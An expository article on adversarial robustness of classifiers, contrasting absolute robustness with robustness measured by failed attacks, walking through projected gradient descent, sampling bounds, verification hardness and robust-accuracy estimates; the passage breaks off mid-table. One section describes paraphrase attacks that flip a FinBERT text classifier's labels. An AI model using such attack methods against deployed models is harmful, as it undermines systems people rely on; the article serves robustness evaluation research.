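# Absolute and empirical adversarial robustness: what a failed attack shows, and when its failure rate undoes a robustness claim

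## What does it mean for a model to be robust at one input?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input within stated limits. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces much of the interest to Szegedy and colleagues, who published pairs of images that look the same to people but that a classifier put into different classes. A permitted change that makes a model fail in this way is called an adversarial example, as is the altered input.

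A model is absolutely robust at an input if no adversarial example exists there. It is empirically robust there if one particular attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, ran to completion and found none. People who rely on the model normally care about absolute robustness.

### What the attacker may do

Whether a model is robust at an input depends on which changes are permitted. If an attacker may swap the horse for a photograph of a truck, the model will correctly answer "truck". A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may know, change and aim at. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

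The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one chosen in advance. For a malware detector, perhaps the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as benign. The permitted changes also differ by field. An attacker may rewrite malware heavily as long as it still does its damage, whereas *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) uses the example of a spam email that loses a single word. The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, which means knowing the model and all its parameters. This convention follows the old principle from cryptography that security should not depend on a secret design.

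What an attacker knows can greatly affect an attack, but it does not affect absolute robustness, because a harmful change either exists or does not. Diochnos and colleagues make this point about their own definitions, under which a nearby bad input counts even if nobody could feasibly compute it.

For absolute robustness, the threat model only needs to define what counts as failure and the perturbation set, S(x). This set contains x itself and every changed version of x that the attacker may produce. For images, the most common choice is a ball of radius ε in the maximum norm, which contains every image that differs from the original by at most ε in each individual value.

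The most common radius is ε = 8/255. A digital colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range. The attacker can change every value at once, each in its own direction, because the maximum norm measures only the largest single change.

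*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set this budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. 8/255 is still the common setting for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at 8/255, compared with 20 for the alternative that measures Euclidean distance.

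Researchers chose 8/255 so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. They did not derive it from what a real attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues concede that such balls match real threats poorly, but defend them as well-defined and add that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### The definition

Write f for the classifier and y for the correct label of x. Absolute robustness is then

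R(x, y) = 1 if f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), and R(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

Zhang and Sun state the same condition as a denial: there is no x′ within distance ε that the classifier labels wrongly.

R takes only two values because the definition covers every member of the perturbation set. A single misclassified x′ makes R equal to 0, however the model classifies the other members. A tester who had checked all the members but one, and found them all correctly classified, would still not know R. The set is also very large. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and 3,072 brightness values, three for each pixel. At ε = 8/255, each value can move up to eight steps up or down, which gives it 17 possible settings, or fewer if it is near either end of the scale. The set can therefore hold 17^3,072 images, roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. Even for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten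 digits, Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of one image at more than 10^200.

Random sampling is little help in finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. If the members of a perturbation set failed at that rate, R would be 0, just as it would if half of them failed. Some researchers find this too strict and ask instead whether the share of failing members stays below a tolerance, a property called probabilistic robustness. Mu and Lim object that the tolerance itself then needs to be justified. Another problem is that a deliberate attacker does not choose changes at random.

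The same definition has an equivalent form in terms of distance. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define the pointwise robustness of a network at an input as the smallest radius at which it stops being robust there, or in other words the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Call this minimum adversarial distance d(x). For an input that the model classifies correctly, R = 1 exactly when d(x) is greater than ε. (Pixel values come in steps, so a nearest adversarial example exists whenever there is any at all. On a continuous scale d(x) is an infimum, and the case d(x) = ε needs separate treatment.)

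The distance d(x) carries more information than R, because R covers only one radius and d(x) determines the result at every radius. Suppose one image has its nearest adversarial example at 1/255 and another at 7/255. Both get R = 0 at the standard budget, although a change of one brightness step is enough to break the first and the second withstands changes of up to six steps. Bastani and colleagues define two statistics from d(x). Adversarial frequency is how often d(x) falls within ε, and adversarial severity is the average of d(x) over those inputs, where a smaller average is worse. The two can rank networks differently, since one network may fail on fewer inputs than another but under smaller changes. Bastani and colleagues regard frequency as typically the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

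Establishing d(x) exactly requires both an adversarial example at that distance and a proof that none lies closer. An adversarial example alone gives only an upper bound on d(x).

### Wrong from the start, and wrong compared with what

Some inputs are misclassified even without a perturbation. Under the definition above they get R = 0, since x belongs to its own perturbation set and already has the wrong label. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers often, but not always, require the original input to be classified correctly before they call anything an adversarial example. Mu and Lim ask whether a misclassified input with a correctly classified neighbour should count as the "adversarial" point relative to that neighbour. A simple solution is to let R = 0 cover both ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples, but to call an input vulnerable only if the model classifies it correctly and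 an adversarial example exists for it. An ordinary mistake then lowers R but does not count as a successful attack.

A second choice is what counts as a wrong answer at x′. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in the literature, which differ in what they compare f(x′) with.

| Name | x′ counts as a failure if f(x′) differs from | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the model's own answer at x | nothing beyond the model |
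| Corrupted instance | the true label of x | the label of x |
| Error region | the true label of x′ | the label of every changed input |

R as defined above follows the corrupted-instance version. Under prediction change, which Bastani and colleagues use, even a classifier that answers "horse" to every picture counts as robust at every input. The two versions agree, however, on inputs that the model classifies correctly, because its answer for x is then the true label.

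The error-region version best captures what "wrong" means, but it is also the least practical. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls it typically not measurable, because testers usually have no labels for perturbed points. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) still prefers it, because under the corrupted-instance version even a classifier that labels every point correctly can count as non-robust. This happens whenever the perturbation set crosses a real boundary between classes.

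The versions can give very different results for the same model. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of bits where the true rule answers "yes" only if certain bits are all 1, and the model has learned a rule of the same form, possibly with different bits. If the true rule has 10 bits and the learned rule has 100, then by their formula an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the model's answer, which looks very robust. By the error-region definition, at most 11 flips on average are enough. The attacker turns the 10 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true answer "yes", while the model still answers "no".

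All three versions agree if the model is right on the original input and no permitted change alters the true label. For small balls around photographs, researchers mostly assume that the label stays the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by showing people images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 model in an attack at 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images, and that people would score only about 90% on such data. At such an input, R = 0 may only mean that the model agrees with human observers. The assumption is good enough for most inputs, but it doesn't justify expecting R = 1 at all of them.

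### Why R is seldom computed

Checking the members one by one is infeasible, but it is also unnecessary. Many classifiers are ReLU networks, built from additions, multiplications by constants and the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find the worst input of a linear function. However, the number of on-off patterns can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units can have more than 10^90 patterns.

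Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that no fast method is likely to decide robustness in every case. Deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within ε of a given input is NP-complete, and deciding whether it has none, and so is robust there, is coNP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. The complete problems of a class are its hardest, because a fast method for one would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Marro and Lombardi use the prediction-change definition of robustness, which coincides with R at correctly classified inputs.

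Marro and Lombardi's proof turns 3SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle, into a classifier. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a given list, where each clause has three terms. The classifier is a network with n inputs that reads a value above ½ as "true" and any other value as "false". Every input starts at ½, and ε is also ½, so the attacker can move each input anywhere between 0 and 1. The network is built to output 0 at the starting point, and elsewhere it outputs 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies all the clauses. An adversarial example therefore exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone with a fast, always correct test for adversarial examples could solve every 3SAT puzzle fast.

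Their main theorem is that, assuming a standard conjecture about complexity classes, training a ReLU network to be robust at even one input is harder still, because it requires both finding parameters and checking that every permitted change to the input is harmless under them. They offer this as one explanation of why attackers have so often broken published defences.

The theorems are worst-case results, so they imply less about ordinary networks than they may seem to. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks to fit the proof, without asking how likely such networks are to arise in practice, and they cite special families of classifiers for which fast exact methods exist. It may be easy to determine whether a given trained network is robust at a given input. A network also isn't safe from attack just because attacking it is NP-complete. Carlini and colleagues note that an adversary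 can often reduce an otherwise excellent model to random guessing. Finding an adversarial example takes little effort where they are plentiful, and the hard cases are inputs where they are rare or absent.

Still, the hardness is not limited to one peculiar construction. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, cites Soltanalian's result that, under a standard assumption, no verifier that is always correct and always gives an answer runs in expected polynomial time, even when random noise is added to every weight and bias. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds coNP-completeness for ReLU networks only four units wide when they are applied repeatedly to their own output. Neither result is about networks trained on photographs, so we still have to judge from experience how hard a typical trained network is to verify.

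Exact verification is also hard in practice. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers, the programs that decide R exactly, scale poorly because their running time grows exponentially, while faster incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are difficult to verify. To find exact distances for some 2,300 images from each of two datasets, Marro and Lombardi used networks of at most about 80,000 parameters, and the experiment still took around 45,000 core-hours. By comparison, the largest CIFAR-10 models that Bartoldson and colleagues trained have 316 million parameters.

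The two possible values of R also differ in the evidence that can support them. If R = 0, there is an x′ that shows it. Anyone with the model can check x′ in moments by measuring its distance from x and running the classifier on it once, whether x′ came from an algorithm or a guess. Marro and Lombardi use this check to show that the attack problem belongs to NP.

R = 1 has no witness of this kind. For some networks and inputs, a verifier can produce a proof, called a certificate. But if every robust input of every ReLU network had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be equal, which few complexity theorists believe. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A heuristic attack proves R = 0 if it finds an adversarial example within ε, but it can miss one that exists, so R may be 0 or 1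 when it finds nothing.

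## What does a failed attack show about that input?

When an attack fails, the model has given the right answer at every point the attack tried. How much this reveals about the rest of the perturbation set depends on how the attack chose those points. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) describes it as one of the default methods for testing image classifiers.

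### How projected gradient descent works

PGD searches for the permitted change that maximizes the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model does on an input. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it rises as that probability falls. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss. For each of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, and how quickly.

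The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting image in the perturbation set. (The simplest version starts from the original image.)
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every brightness value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set. Wherever a value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest permitted value. Values must also stay on the scale from 0 to 1.
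4. Run the classifier on the new image. If the label is wrong, stop, because this image is an adversarial example.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the permitted number of iterations runs out. Then restart from a new random image or report failure.

Write δ for the difference between the current image and the original, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and P for the projection. Steps 2 and 3 are then

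δ_new = P(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ))).

Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps and α is 2. If a value is 7 steps above its original and its gradient is positive, step 2 moves it to 9 above and the projection brings it back to 8.

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the maximum norm limits the change to each brightness value separately. Close to x, the loss is roughly linear, so a change δ raises it by about the sum of g_i · δ_i, where g_i is the gradient for brightness value i. The attacker can choose each δ_i freely between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. An attack that takes a single step of this size is called the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) described PGD, which takes repeated steps, as a more powerful version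 of it.

If a two-class model's score were a linear function of the image, one failed full-size step would prove that R = 1, since no other permitted change could move the score further. But a deep network's loss is curved, so PGD can climb to a local peak where the model is still right and miss a higher peak elsewhere in the set that would have fooled it. Random restarts are meant to help with this. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes them as a way to keep the search from getting stuck, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from them, especially against models trained for robustness. Gradient search can also fail for other reasons, such as uninformative gradients.

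PGD often tries fewer distinct images than its iteration count suggests. Doldo and colleagues ran it for up to 1,000 iterations per image on 12 robust models, starting from the original image with α = ε/4. Successful attacks took a median of two or three iterations on every model. Failed attacks often ended up in a loop. This version of PGD has no randomness, so once it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same sequence forever. A typical loop alternates between two images on the surface of the ball.

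For one of the CIFAR-10 models, the median failed run began to repeat itself after 40 iterations. The other 960 would only have checked the same few images again. A report of "1,000 iterations without success" can therefore mean that the attack tried about 40 different images, out of a set that may hold 17^3,072. Loops came later on some models, after a median of 442 iterations on another CIFAR-10 model, and on two CIFAR-100 models the median failed run used all 1,000 iterations without looping. (CIFAR-100 is a sister collection with a hundred classes.)

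### Defining empirical robustness

Let C_A(x) be the set of images that attack A checks when it starts from x. This set is finite, and it lies inside S(x). Empirical robustness is

R_A(x, y) = 1 if f(x) = y and f(x′) = y for every x′ in C_A(x), and R_A(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

The only difference from the definition of R is that C_A(x) has taken the place of S(x). Mu and Lim set out several notions of robustness in a table and call this one "adversarial accuracy". Their table marks absolute robustness as intractable and adversarial accuracy as computable. It adds that when the computable condition holds, nobody knows whether a further search would find an adversarial example. (A sentence in their running text has this backwards and infers from an unsuccessful search that the model is not robust.)

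R can never exceed R_A. If R = 1, the model is right on every member of S(x), including x. S(x) contains every image in C_A(x), so the model is right on those too, and R_A = 1. So if R_A = 0, then R = 0.

The proof assumes that the attack stays inside the perturbation set. If a programming error makes PGD skip the projection, it may report a "success" at an image that the threat model doesn't permit, and R_A can then be 0 at a robust input. PGD can also leave the set when S(x) contains only storable images, because a random start usually gives brightness values between the 256 storable ones. The tester then has to round the result and run the classifier again. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so models with random outputs need a modified definition.

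The result also depends on which images the tester checks. Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in three popular software libraries do not check for misclassification during the run. If the tester then checks only the final image, C_A(x) contains only that image and the original. R_A could then be 1 even though PGD produced an adversarial example at an earlier step.

For a single input, there are four possible cases:

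| Model's answer on x | Adversarial example exists? | Attack finds one? | R_A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | not applicable | not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| right | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| right | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| right | no | no | 1 | 1 |

The tester cannot tell the last two rows apart. In both, the model was right on x and the attack came back with nothing.

A failure can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let π be the share of correctly classified inputs that are vulnerable, and let m be the attack's miss rate, the share of vulnerable inputs on which it finds nothing. If the attack fails on a randomly chosen input that the model classifies correctly, the probability that the input is vulnerable anyway is

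πm / (πm + 1 − π).

If half of these inputs are vulnerable and the attack misses one vulnerable input in ten, an input on which the attack fails has about a 9% chance of being vulnerable, so the failure is good evidence of robustness. If the attack misses nine in ten, that chance is 47%, barely less than the 50% before the attack.

What a failed attack shows depends just as much on the kind of model. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a network without special training for robustness labelled 94.78% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under a strong combination of attacks. If a weaker attack fails on an image that this network classifies correctly, an adversarial example still exists for that image, because the stronger attacks found one.

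### The same input under different attacks

R depends only on the model, the input, its label and the perturbation set. R_A also depends on the attack, its settings, its budget and its random seed, because these affect which images the attack checks. A model's empirical robustness at an input is therefore well defined only when these are specified.

Doldo and colleagues compared PGD with Auto-PGD, a variant that adapts its step size and uses momentum. They ran Auto-PGD's existing implementation without tuning it to each model. On one CIFAR-10 model, 69.35% of the test images survived Auto-PGD and 62.02% survived PGD. Since the test set has 10,000 images, PGD found adversarial examples for at least 733 images that had R_A = 1 under Auto-PGD. On another CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack: 58.38% of the images survived it, and 59.61% survived PGD.

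The results for different budgets support the point about loops. Doldo and colleagues report PGD results for seven CIFAR models at both 500 and 1,000 iterations. On the four models where PGD soon fell into loops, the extra 500 iterations exposed no more images. Restarting from a random point after each loop, within the original 500 iterations, exposed between 25 and 34 more images on each of them. On the other three models, doubling the iterations exposed between one and nine more. On two of these three, PGD exposed fewer images with restarts than without, one fewer on one model and three fewer on the other.

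If a tester extends an attack to check new images as well as all the old ones, R_A can fall from 1 to 0 but cannot rise. The same is true if the tester combines several attacks and sets R_A to 0 when any of them succeeds. The combined result is at least as close to R as the result of any single attack, but it can't fall below R. Salvatore and colleagues, who use such a combination, point out that a stronger, undiscovered attack might find more adversarial images.

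Mu and Lim also argue that ranking models by their performance against one attack may not rank them by absolute robustness. Many robust models learn from adversarial examples that an attack generates during training, a method known as adversarial training. Such a model may do well against that attack without doing equally well against others.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the guide to a widely used software library, uses "empirical robustness" in another sense, to mean an average perturbation size. The library divides the size of each successful change by the size of the input and averages the results, leaving out inputs on which the attack failed. Suppose an attack breaks one model on all of 100 inputs with changes averaging 2%, and breaks another on just one input with a change of 1%. The first model scores higher on this measure, although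 the attack broke it every time. If the attack never succeeds, the formula divides by zero.

### What failed random draws show

Random sampling is a much simpler attack. The tester draws images uniformly at random from S(x) and runs the classifier on them. When this attack fails, it gives an exact statistical statement, unlike PGD.

Let p be the share of S(x) that consists of adversarial examples. One draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of clean draws would be very unlikely. To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, we find the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

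p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

If none of 10,000 random draws from the set is adversarial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fraction of the set that is adversarial is about 0.03%. If the fraction were larger, fewer than 5% of runs of 10,000 draws would contain no adversarial examples.

This limits the volume of the adversarial region but does not show that the region is empty. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, 0.03% of the perturbation set could still be about 10^3,776 images, and R is 0 if even one image in the set is adversarial.

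The gap also matters in practice. Suppose a two-class linear model has 3,072 inputs with weights of equal size, and its answer changes when the score moves by half of the most that the attacker can achieve. If one unit is the effect of moving one value by the full ε, the attacker can move the score by up to 3,072 units and needs 1,536. In a random draw, some values push the score up and others push it down, so they mostly cancel. The total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 32 units, so 1,536 is 48 standard deviations away. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, the chance that a draw reaches 1,536 is less than 1 in 10^166. Ten thousand random draws, or even a billion, would almost certainly not find an adversarial example. PGD would find one by its third step, because it moves all 3,072 values in the harmful direction together.

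The formula applies to PGD's restarts if each starts from an independent random point, with p as the chance that one restart succeeds. It does not apply to PGD's iterations, because each one depends on the last. After five failed restarts, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is 45%, so a sixth restart might well succeed. After 100 failures, the limit falls to 3%. However many restarts fail, the limit applies only to PGD with those settings, and a different attack may still succeed.

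### Making the share of failures the goal

Sampling can measure p, the share of bad points, but cannot establish that there are none, which is one reason to aim for probabilistic robustness instead. The yes-or-no version of probabilistic robustness compares p with a tolerance. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version, the probability that the model answers correctly after a random perturbation. With uniform perturbations, this is 1 − p.

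The case for probabilistic robustness is mainly practical. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable level. This is reasonable where the disturbances are random, as with camera noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes worst-case training as too conservative, and proves that learning to withstand most perturbations takes no more training examples than ordinary learning. Learning to withstand all of them can take arbitrarily many.

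A good score on random perturbations does not imply a good score on perturbations chosen by an attacker, so probabilistic robustness is a weak case for security against deliberate attacks. The linear model above has a probabilistic robustness that no experiment could distinguish from 1, yet PGD breaks it in three steps. The two kinds of robustness can also differ in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training usually improves both. Methods that aim at probabilistic robustness tend to give better accuracy on unchanged images but somewhat less robustness to attacks.

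Mu and Lim point out that a finite sample cannot establish with certainty that p is below the tolerance. A tester therefore has to choose an acceptable chance of error as well as a tolerance. Mu and Lim also criticise earlier work for estimating p from just 100 draws. Even if all 100 are clean, p could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

Mu and Lim propose "tower robustness" to remove both numbers from the definition. It is the probability that the model correctly labels a point chosen by drawing an input at random from the data, then drawing a point at random from that input's perturbation set. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which the overall average equals the average of the averages for each input. Tower robustness is a single number for the whole model that is easy to interpret and needs no tolerance. Mu and Lim argue that it is more useful than absolute robustness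 when a new input arrives, because nobody knows in advance whether that input has adversarial examples, and how often the model will be wrong is what matters in practice.

To bound tower robustness from below, they run an exact binomial test on each test image to check whether its failure rate is small enough. With the default 10% tolerance and 10% chance of error, an image passes after 22 draws without a failure, because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. Their formula then converts the share of images that pass into a guaranteed tower robustness. At the default settings, this guarantee is only about 74% even if every image passes, so a better one requires stricter tests and more draws. Among six CIFAR-10 models, a model trained on random perturbations had the best guarantee, at just over 90.6%, and one trained with PGD was second, at slightly above 80%.

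This ranking seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training usually does better even on random perturbations. One likely reason is that tower robustness also counts ordinary mistakes, so models trained on random perturbations score higher because of their higher clean accuracy. Whatever the reason, the measure can rank a model higher even though it is easier to attack.

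A model's tower robustness is at least as high as the share of inputs at which it is absolutely robust, because every random draw at an input with R = 1 gives the right answer. Mu and Lim therefore count each certified input in full and use sampling to estimate robustness at the others. But a model with tower robustness of almost 1 could still be absolutely robust nowhere, because it could have an adversarial example next to every input.

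### When a finite search can stand in for the whole set

A failed search would be far more informative if the candidates were spread so densely that the search could not miss an adversarial example. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, work out how dense they would have to be. They study attacks that paraphrase a sentence to change a classifier's answer while keeping the sentence's meaning. A second language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the attacker may use any paraphrase whose list is within distance η of the original's.

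Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari distinguish two kinds of attackability. Finite-search attackability is the probability that a given procedure finds a paraphrase that changes the answer among its limited list of candidates. Continuous attackability is the probability that some point within distance η would change the answer, if paraphrases filled the space without gaps and the classifier's score changed linearly with distance. The first cannot exceed the second, apart from the error in the linear approximation. If a procedure finds no such paraphrase on n independent inputs, the upper limit on its finite-search attackability at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same as for p after n clean random draws. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that this limit does not apply to continuous attackability.

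The main condition for absolute and empirical robustness to agree is that the attack's candidates cover the set of inputs within distance η of the original. Under a linear approximation, let k be the most that the classifier's score can change per unit of distance. Suppose that every point within distance η − r of the original has a candidate no more than r away. The worst of these points changes the score by (η − r)k, so the candidate nearest to it changes the score by at least (η − 2r)k. If even that candidate fails to change the classifier's answer, no point within distance η − 2r can change it. When r is a tenth of η, a failed search therefore proves robustness over 80% of the original distance, provided that the approximation holds.

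The number of candidates needed to cover the set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes covering it infeasible for images. Covering the standard ball around a CIFAR-10 image to within a tenth of its radius in the maximum norm would take about 10^3,072 candidates. Random candidates can also cover the set, but only if there are enough of them and they can land in every part of it. A generator that picks from a discrete list of paraphrases cannot reach every part.

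An attacker who knows which direction changes the score fastest needs much less computation, because a few candidates spaced along that line can come close to the worst case. PGD's gradient step uses the same idea, which again works only as far as the score is close to linear.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested this on FinBERT, a model that classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They used 185 sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly, with a median of 35 usable paraphrases per sentence. When they searched only 4 paraphrases per sentence, they could change FinBERT's answer on at most 11% of the sentences. This rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all of them. The search of 4 therefore missed more than two thirds of the sentences that the full search showed to be vulnerable.

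The linear model predicted that 97% of sentences were vulnerable, 58 points more than the full search found. This difference doesn't show that the search missed those sentences, because for every sentence the linear model underestimated the distance needed to change the answer. The spacing of the candidates is better evidence that the search was incomplete. Along the direction that matters most for the answer, the median sentence had a gap between neighbouring candidates of about 83% of the permitted distance, even at large budgets. The true share of vulnerable sentences is therefore at least 39%, and the experiment doesn't determine how much higher it is.

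The linear model was better at ranking sentences. In pairs where some paraphrase within the median distance could change the answer for one sentence but none did for the other, it scored the first as easier to attack 91% of the time. A tester could use such a ranking to decide which failed searches to repeat more thoroughly.

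## How do the two notions extend from one input to a dataset?

R and R_A describe a model at a single input, whereas people usually want to know how well it resists attack in general. This takes an average over the inputs that the model is likely to meet. Suppose these inputs and their correct labels come from some probability distribution. Absolute robust accuracy, ρ, and empirical robust accuracy, ρ_A, are then the expected values of R and R_A:

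ρ = E[R(x, y)] and ρ_A = E[R_A(x, y)].

Because R is either 0 or 1, ρ is also the probability that the model is absolutely robust at a randomly drawn input. If the attack involves random choices, such as where PGD starts, the expectation in ρ_A averages over those choices too.

Nobody can test every input in the distribution, so testers take n inputs and average over them:

estimate of ρ_A = (R_A(x_1, y_1) + … + R_A(x_n, y_n)) / n.

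The same formula with R in place of R_A estimates ρ, but it needs the exact value of R at every test input. Researchers tend to call both quantities "robust accuracy". Croce and colleagues define the term as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under all permitted perturbations, which is ρ. The figures on their leaderboard are values of ρ_A, which they describe as upper bounds.

The bound follows directly from the inequality at each input. R is never greater than R_A, so the sum of the R values over any set of inputs is never greater than the sum of the R_A values. Dividing both by n gives the same inequality for the averages. R_A also requires the right answer on the unchanged input, so ρ_A cannot exceed the clean accuracy c. Together,

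ρ ≤ ρ_A ≤ c.

Suppose a model classifies nine of ten inputs correctly. Adversarial examples exist for five of those nine, and the attack finds them for three. Then accuracy c is 90%, absolute robustness ρ is 40% and empirical robustness ρ_A is 60%. The 20-point overestimate comes from the two vulnerable inputs that the attack missed, so it depends on the attack's miss rate. Some papers exclude inputs that the model misclassified before the attack and report the share of the rest that survived. Here that share, which is the attack's raw failure rate, is six out of nine, or 67%. Comparing this rate for one model with ρ_A for another would make the first model look better than it is.

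### Sampling error and search error

The number a tester reports can differ from ρ for two reasons. The tester tried only some of the inputs in the distribution (sampling error), and the attack checked only some of the images in each perturbation set (search error).

Sampling error is easy to calculate. If a share p of n independently drawn inputs survives the attack, the 95% margin of error is about

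1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 60% measured on 1,000 inputs, this error is 3 percentage points. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, it is about 1 point. The error can go in either direction, and halving it takes four times as many inputs.

The search error, ρ_A − ρ, does not depend on the number of test inputs, n. More inputs give a more precise estimate of ρ_A but do not change ρ_A. If a model has ρ = 40% and an attack gives ρ_A = 60%, a test on 1,000 inputs would typically produce an interval of about 57% to 63%. A test on a million inputs would narrow it to between 59.9% and 60.1%, which still excludes the true value of 40%.

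Carlini and colleagues explain why estimating ρ takes more than sampling. To measure how a model does on average, it is often enough to take the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand samples. But ρ is an average of worst cases, so each sampled input also requires a search for its worst case.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured search errors far larger than any sampling error. They took 42 pretrained image models, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and ran PGD on the images each one classified correctly (851 to 975 per model). For ViT-B/16, 60.1% of these images survived 10 steps of PGD and 8.4% survived 200 steps. The sampling margin around 60.1% is just over 3 points, so a tester who ran only the shorter attack could have correctly calculated a range of 57% to 63% and still been wrong by about 50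 points. Both attacks used the same images, so the choice of images cannot explain the drop.

Both figures are survival rates among correctly classified images, so the corresponding values of ρ_A are somewhat lower. They also slightly overstate the model's robustness, because Huang and colleagues counted an image as surviving if the correct class still outscored the class that originally came second, even if a third class now outscored both.

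A tester cannot correct for search error by subtracting a standard amount. Under the same change from 10 to 200 steps, DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 points, while 17 of the 42 models lost at least 20. The survival rate at 10 steps was unrelated to the later loss (rank correlation −0.006). Another measurement from the same short attack had a rank correlation of 0.81 with that loss. Huang and colleagues recorded how much further 10 steps of PGD pushed the model towards a wrong answer than a single step did, on a scale that adjusts for the model's sensitivity. If a short attack gains a lot from its extra steps, a longer one will probably gain more.

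Most of these models were not trained against attacks. Huang and colleagues also tested four that were, and increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps did not reduce the number of images counted as robust for any of them. This suggests that search error is smaller for such models, at least at the small radius in the experiment, although 200 steps of PGD can also miss adversarial examples.

Sampling error can also occur without search error. If a verifier settles R exactly for 1,000 test inputs and finds R = 1 at 600 of them, the estimate of ρ for the whole distribution still has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs cover a specific set of inputs and guarantee nothing about any others. The margin of error is also valid only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use.

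### Why the order of operations matters

Testers often run several attacks, since one may find an adversarial example that another misses. They can combine the results into a single number in two ways that sound alike. They can compute the robust accuracy under each attack and report the lowest, or they can count an input as robust only if every attack failed on it and report the fraction of inputs that are robust.

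Suppose there are four inputs, all classified correctly, and two attacks that break different halves of them:

| Input | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
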